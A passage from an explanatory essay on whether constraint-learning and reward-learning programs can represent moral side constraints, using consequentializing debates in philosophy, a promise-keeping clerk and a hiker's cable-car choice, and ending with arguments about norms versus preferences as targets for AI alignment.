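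The personal cost function gives no such weight to the present. The clerk's total is 1 if the clerk breaks a promise today and 2 otherwise. No policy meets a budget of 0, and a training program that keeps raising the Lagrange multiplier will move towards the policy with the fewest broken promises, which breaks one today. When some violation is unavoidable, the constraint becomes a goal to promote.

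### Rewriting a rule as a ranking of outcomes

Some philosophers reply that you can always restate rules about actions as rankings of outcomes, as long as the description of an outcome includes how it came about. Amartya Sen distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is only the final result, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process. Walking to a gate by the path or over newly sown grass leads to the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes. Someone who ranks comprehensive outcomes can therefore prefer the path without appealing to a rule against crossing the grass.

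Philosophers call this kind of rewriting "consequentializing". Brown (2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe for it in *Consequentialize This*, which is to take whatever features of an act are relevant under a moral theory and build them into the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, the rewritten version counts a broken promise as a bad consequence, which outweighs everything else if the ban is absolute. Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that the method works for any plausible theory.

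If broken promises are simply bad, five are worse than one, so on the unusual day in the office the clerk should break one to prevent five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* discusses a similar case, in which Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. The usual solution is to let different people rank outcomes differently. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer two breaches by others to one of his own, but a bystander has no reason to share that preference.

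Nozick anticipated this move in a footnote, where he considers giving a person's own violations an infinite negative weight and calls such devices "gimmicky". He also refers there to a 1968 book on penalty functions, which turn a constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones. Constraint learners that train a policy with a penalty use a closely related technique.

With an infinite penalty, however, breaking one promise and breaking three would both be worth minus infinity, so the agent would have no reason to prefer breaking only one. A philosopher can avoid this by ranking outcomes first by the number of broken promises and then by everything else. But an ordinary reward function gives one finite number for each step, so a large enough gain will outweigh any penalty.

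Uncertainty causes trouble for absolute rules, whether they are written as constraints or as penalties. If every route to a meeting carries a tiny risk of arriving late, a budget of zero for broken appointments forbids every route, and an infinite penalty makes every route infinitely bad. Seth Lazar restates his theory in terms of outcomes so that he can apply decision theory to choices made with imperfect information, but this alone doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

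Brown argues that some theories cannot be consequentialized, including those that allow moral dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. Consequentialism always permits the act with the best outcome, so it cannot make every act wrong. Dreier replies that a theory with such dilemmas is implausible. Others suggest ranking the outcomes in a circle, so that each is worse than another, but Brown denies that a ranking can be circular.

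A reward function has the same limitation in small finite problems, because at least one policy always earns the most. But a CMDP with a budget of zero may have no permitted policy, so it can represent a situation in which every option is wrong. Demonstrations would not teach a program about such situations, because an expert in a dilemma still has to do something, and Scobee and Sastry's program treats whatever the expert does as permitted.

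Brown's definition of consequentialism also requires everyone to have the same goal, which excludes Abe's personal ranking. Reward learning doesn't require this, since each agent can have its own reward function.

### Finding the right ranking

The debate about consequentializing concerns whether a suitable ranking of outcomes exists, but a reward learner also has to find it. The most general method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the original theory's verdict on every possible act and ranks the outcomes of permitted acts above those of forbidden ones. Someone who already had all those verdicts wouldn't need to learn the rule from demonstrations. A reward learner has recordings of only a few situations and must infer the verdicts for the rest.

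A consequentialized theory is meant to agree with the original in every possible situation, but a learned penalty may stop matching a ban once the reward for breaking it grows. For instance, an agent with the 4-point penalty would break a promise to gain 10 points.

Consequentializing therefore lets outcomes represent side constraints, but it doesn't guarantee that IRL will learn them. A hard constraint does generalise better when people would keep a rule no matter what they had to give up, and the program has counted the right violations.

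### The hiker and the cable car

Many process values are reasons for doing something rather than prohibitions. For example, a hiker might always walk up a mountain even though it has a cable car. The view from the top is worth 10 points to her. Riding takes 1 point of effort and walking takes 6.

A hiker walks up a mountain instead of taking the cable car because she values the climb. A constraint learner whose nominal reward includes only the view and the effort predicts that she will ride, because riding earns 9 points and walking earns 4. When she walks, it wrongly infers that the cable car is forbidden.

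This learner cannot represent her real reason. Costs cannot be negative, so a constraint can penalise riding but cannot reward walking. If the nominal reward omits something good about the expert's choice, the learner can explain that choice only by assigning costs to the alternatives.

A reward learner with a feature for "climbs on foot" can give walking a bonus instead. Any bonus above 5 points makes walking the better choice. With a bonus of 10, walking earns 14 and riding earns 9. A 10-point penalty for riding fits the recordings equally well, because walking then earns 4 and riding earns −1, which is the same 5-point lead. If every recording comes from a day when she went up the mountain, the learner can't distinguish the bonus from the penalty, however many recordings it has.

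*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) deals with this kind of ambiguity by adding a normalisation, a rule that picks out one reward from the many that fit. One such rule fixes the reward of a chosen "anchor" action. The hiker's taste then appears as a bonus for walking if the anchor is riding, or as a penalty for riding if the anchor is walking.

That choice affects what the program predicts when the hiker's options change. Suppose she can now stay at the bottom for 0 points. The table compares the three explanations in three cases. In the first, somebody closes the path. In the second, the path is closed and she has left a coat worth 5 points at the top. In the third, she can climb a different hill, which has no cable car and no view and takes 3 points of effort to climb.

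| Explanation of her walking | Path closed | Path closed, coat at the top | Hill with no view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cable car is forbidden | Stays at the bottom | Stays at the bottom | Stays at the bottom |
| Climbing on foot earns a 10-point bonus | Rides | Rides | Climbs |
| Riding carries a 10-point penalty | Stays at the bottom | Rides | Stays at the bottom |

The ban gives the least plausible prediction about the coat, since few people would abandon a coat because they enjoy walking. The bonus describes a hiker who enjoys both the climb itself and the view. The penalty describes a hiker who values the view only if she has climbed to it. Both hikers value how they reach the top, but they behave differently when the path is closed.

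A constraint learner could represent the penalty as a cost with a fixed multiplier, but it could not represent the bonus without changing the nominal reward. If the nominal reward already included her enjoyment of the climb, it would fully explain why she walked, and the learner would correctly find no constraint.

Learning the reward and the constraint together might also avoid the mistake. Shah and colleagues argue that a simple reward and a clear set of hard constraints can explain behaviour more easily than a single complicated reward. But under the maximum-entropy model, the hiker's ten climbs are only 1.07 times as likely with a ban as with the 10-point bonus, so the choice between them would depend mostly on the program's preference for few constraints.

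The false ban would cause more trouble if someone mistook it for a norm. For example, a route planner that applied it to everyone would not send a visitor in a wheelchair up by cable car.

A reward-learning program with features only for the view and the effort would have to infer, wrongly, that the hiker likes effort, and it might predict that she would fill her rucksack with stones to make the walk harder. Adding features helps only if they include the right one.

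### Norms and preferences as targets for AI

The hiker's walking expresses a personal preference, while the clerk follows a norm that other people rely on. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, who also worked on the orchard experiments, and colleagues argue that this distinction should guide the design of AI systems. They propose that a system serving one person in a particular role should follow the standards appropriate to that role. A general-purpose assistant should therefore aim to be a good assistant rather than satisfy whatever preferences its user has.

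They argue that existing methods already work partly in this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of an AI system's answers, and a program learns a reward from their choices. These people usually apply standards such as harmlessness rather than choosing the answers they would want as users. Someone who enjoys crude jokes may still mark a crude answer as worse because the instructions call for it. The comparisons are therefore data about the standard, even though researchers describe them as preferences.

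This argument supports norms as a target for AI, but it does not favour constraint learners over reward learners. If the comparisons reflect a standard of harmlessness, a reward function learned from them already represents that standard, at least approximately.

Consequentializing redescribes a norm as a preference about comprehensive outcomes. It could describe a person who follows the norm against breaking promises as preferring outcomes in which they keep their promises. This suggests the objection that norms are just preferences, but the redescription does not change where the judgements get their authority, which is what concerns Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. If the instructions for comparing answers changed, the person who enjoys crude jokes should judge the answers differently, even though their taste has not changed.

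Knowing which norms deserve to be followed is harder. In some offices, for example, nobody contradicts a senior manager, even to report a danger. A program trained on recordings from such an office would learn a real norm that a good assistant should not follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose normative ideals as the target instead. Because these ideals need not match current practice, recordings of that practice are weaker evidence about them. The preferences of the people the norm harms may be better evidence.

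An assistant that follows role norms still needs to know people's preferences. A good travel assistant needs to know whether the hiker enjoys the climb, because helping her well is part of its role. It should consider that preference when planning her trip, but still refuse to lie to other customers to get her a better room. A program that learned both from behaviour would have to distinguish her tastes from the limits on how the assistant may serve them, and a constraint learner does not automatically make that distinction.

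### Capturing the reason

Even a program that predicted every choice correctly might not represent the reasons behind those choices. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, points out that moral theories explain why acts are right or wrong, as well as identifying which ones are. A consequentialist and a Kantian may approve of the same act for different reasons, the consequentialist because it produces the most good and the Kantian because it respects people as ends in themselves.

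Dreier thinks that two theories with the same verdict on every possible act are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. He argues that we have no concept of a good outcome independent of what we ought to choose. If so, calling an outcome better adds nothing to saying that we should choose it.

The opposing view has a long history. W. D. Ross argued that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad because breaking promises is wrong, so a theory that starts from the badness gets the explanation backwards. Christopher Howard makes a similar objection with a case where the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The natural reason to refuse is that the sixth person is not yours to use. If a personal ranking of outcomes explains your refusal, the reason seems to become your wish not to kill anyone yourself.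 Defenders of the ranking answer that this preference may itself come from the respect you owe the sixth person.

The same complaint applies to the clerk's cost function, which counts the clerk's broken promises but leaves out the people they were made to. This omission can affect behaviour. Suppose the clerk promised to stay late to help a colleague, who then says the help is no longer needed. The clerk no longer has that reason to stay, but a program that counts every promised task left undone as a violation would still make the clerk stay. The recordings would reveal the mistake only if they included a colleague releasing the clerk from a promise.

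Adding the colleague's consent to the state would fix this case, whether the program learns constraints or rewards. Promises made under threat or in response to a lie would require further information. Each addition would bring the program's predictions closer to those of somebody who understood why promises matter. A program that gave the correct verdict in every possible case would have nothing left to capture if Dreier is right, but could still lack the explanation for those verdicts if Schroeder is right.

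Schroeder warns economists and decision theorists to be careful when using outcome-based models to represent theories that are not about outcomes. The warning applies to learned costs as much as to learned rewards. A cost of 1 for breaking a promise and a penalty of 4 points are both numbers attached to an act, and the same numbers would fit a clerk who respects the colleague and a clerk who fears getting caught.
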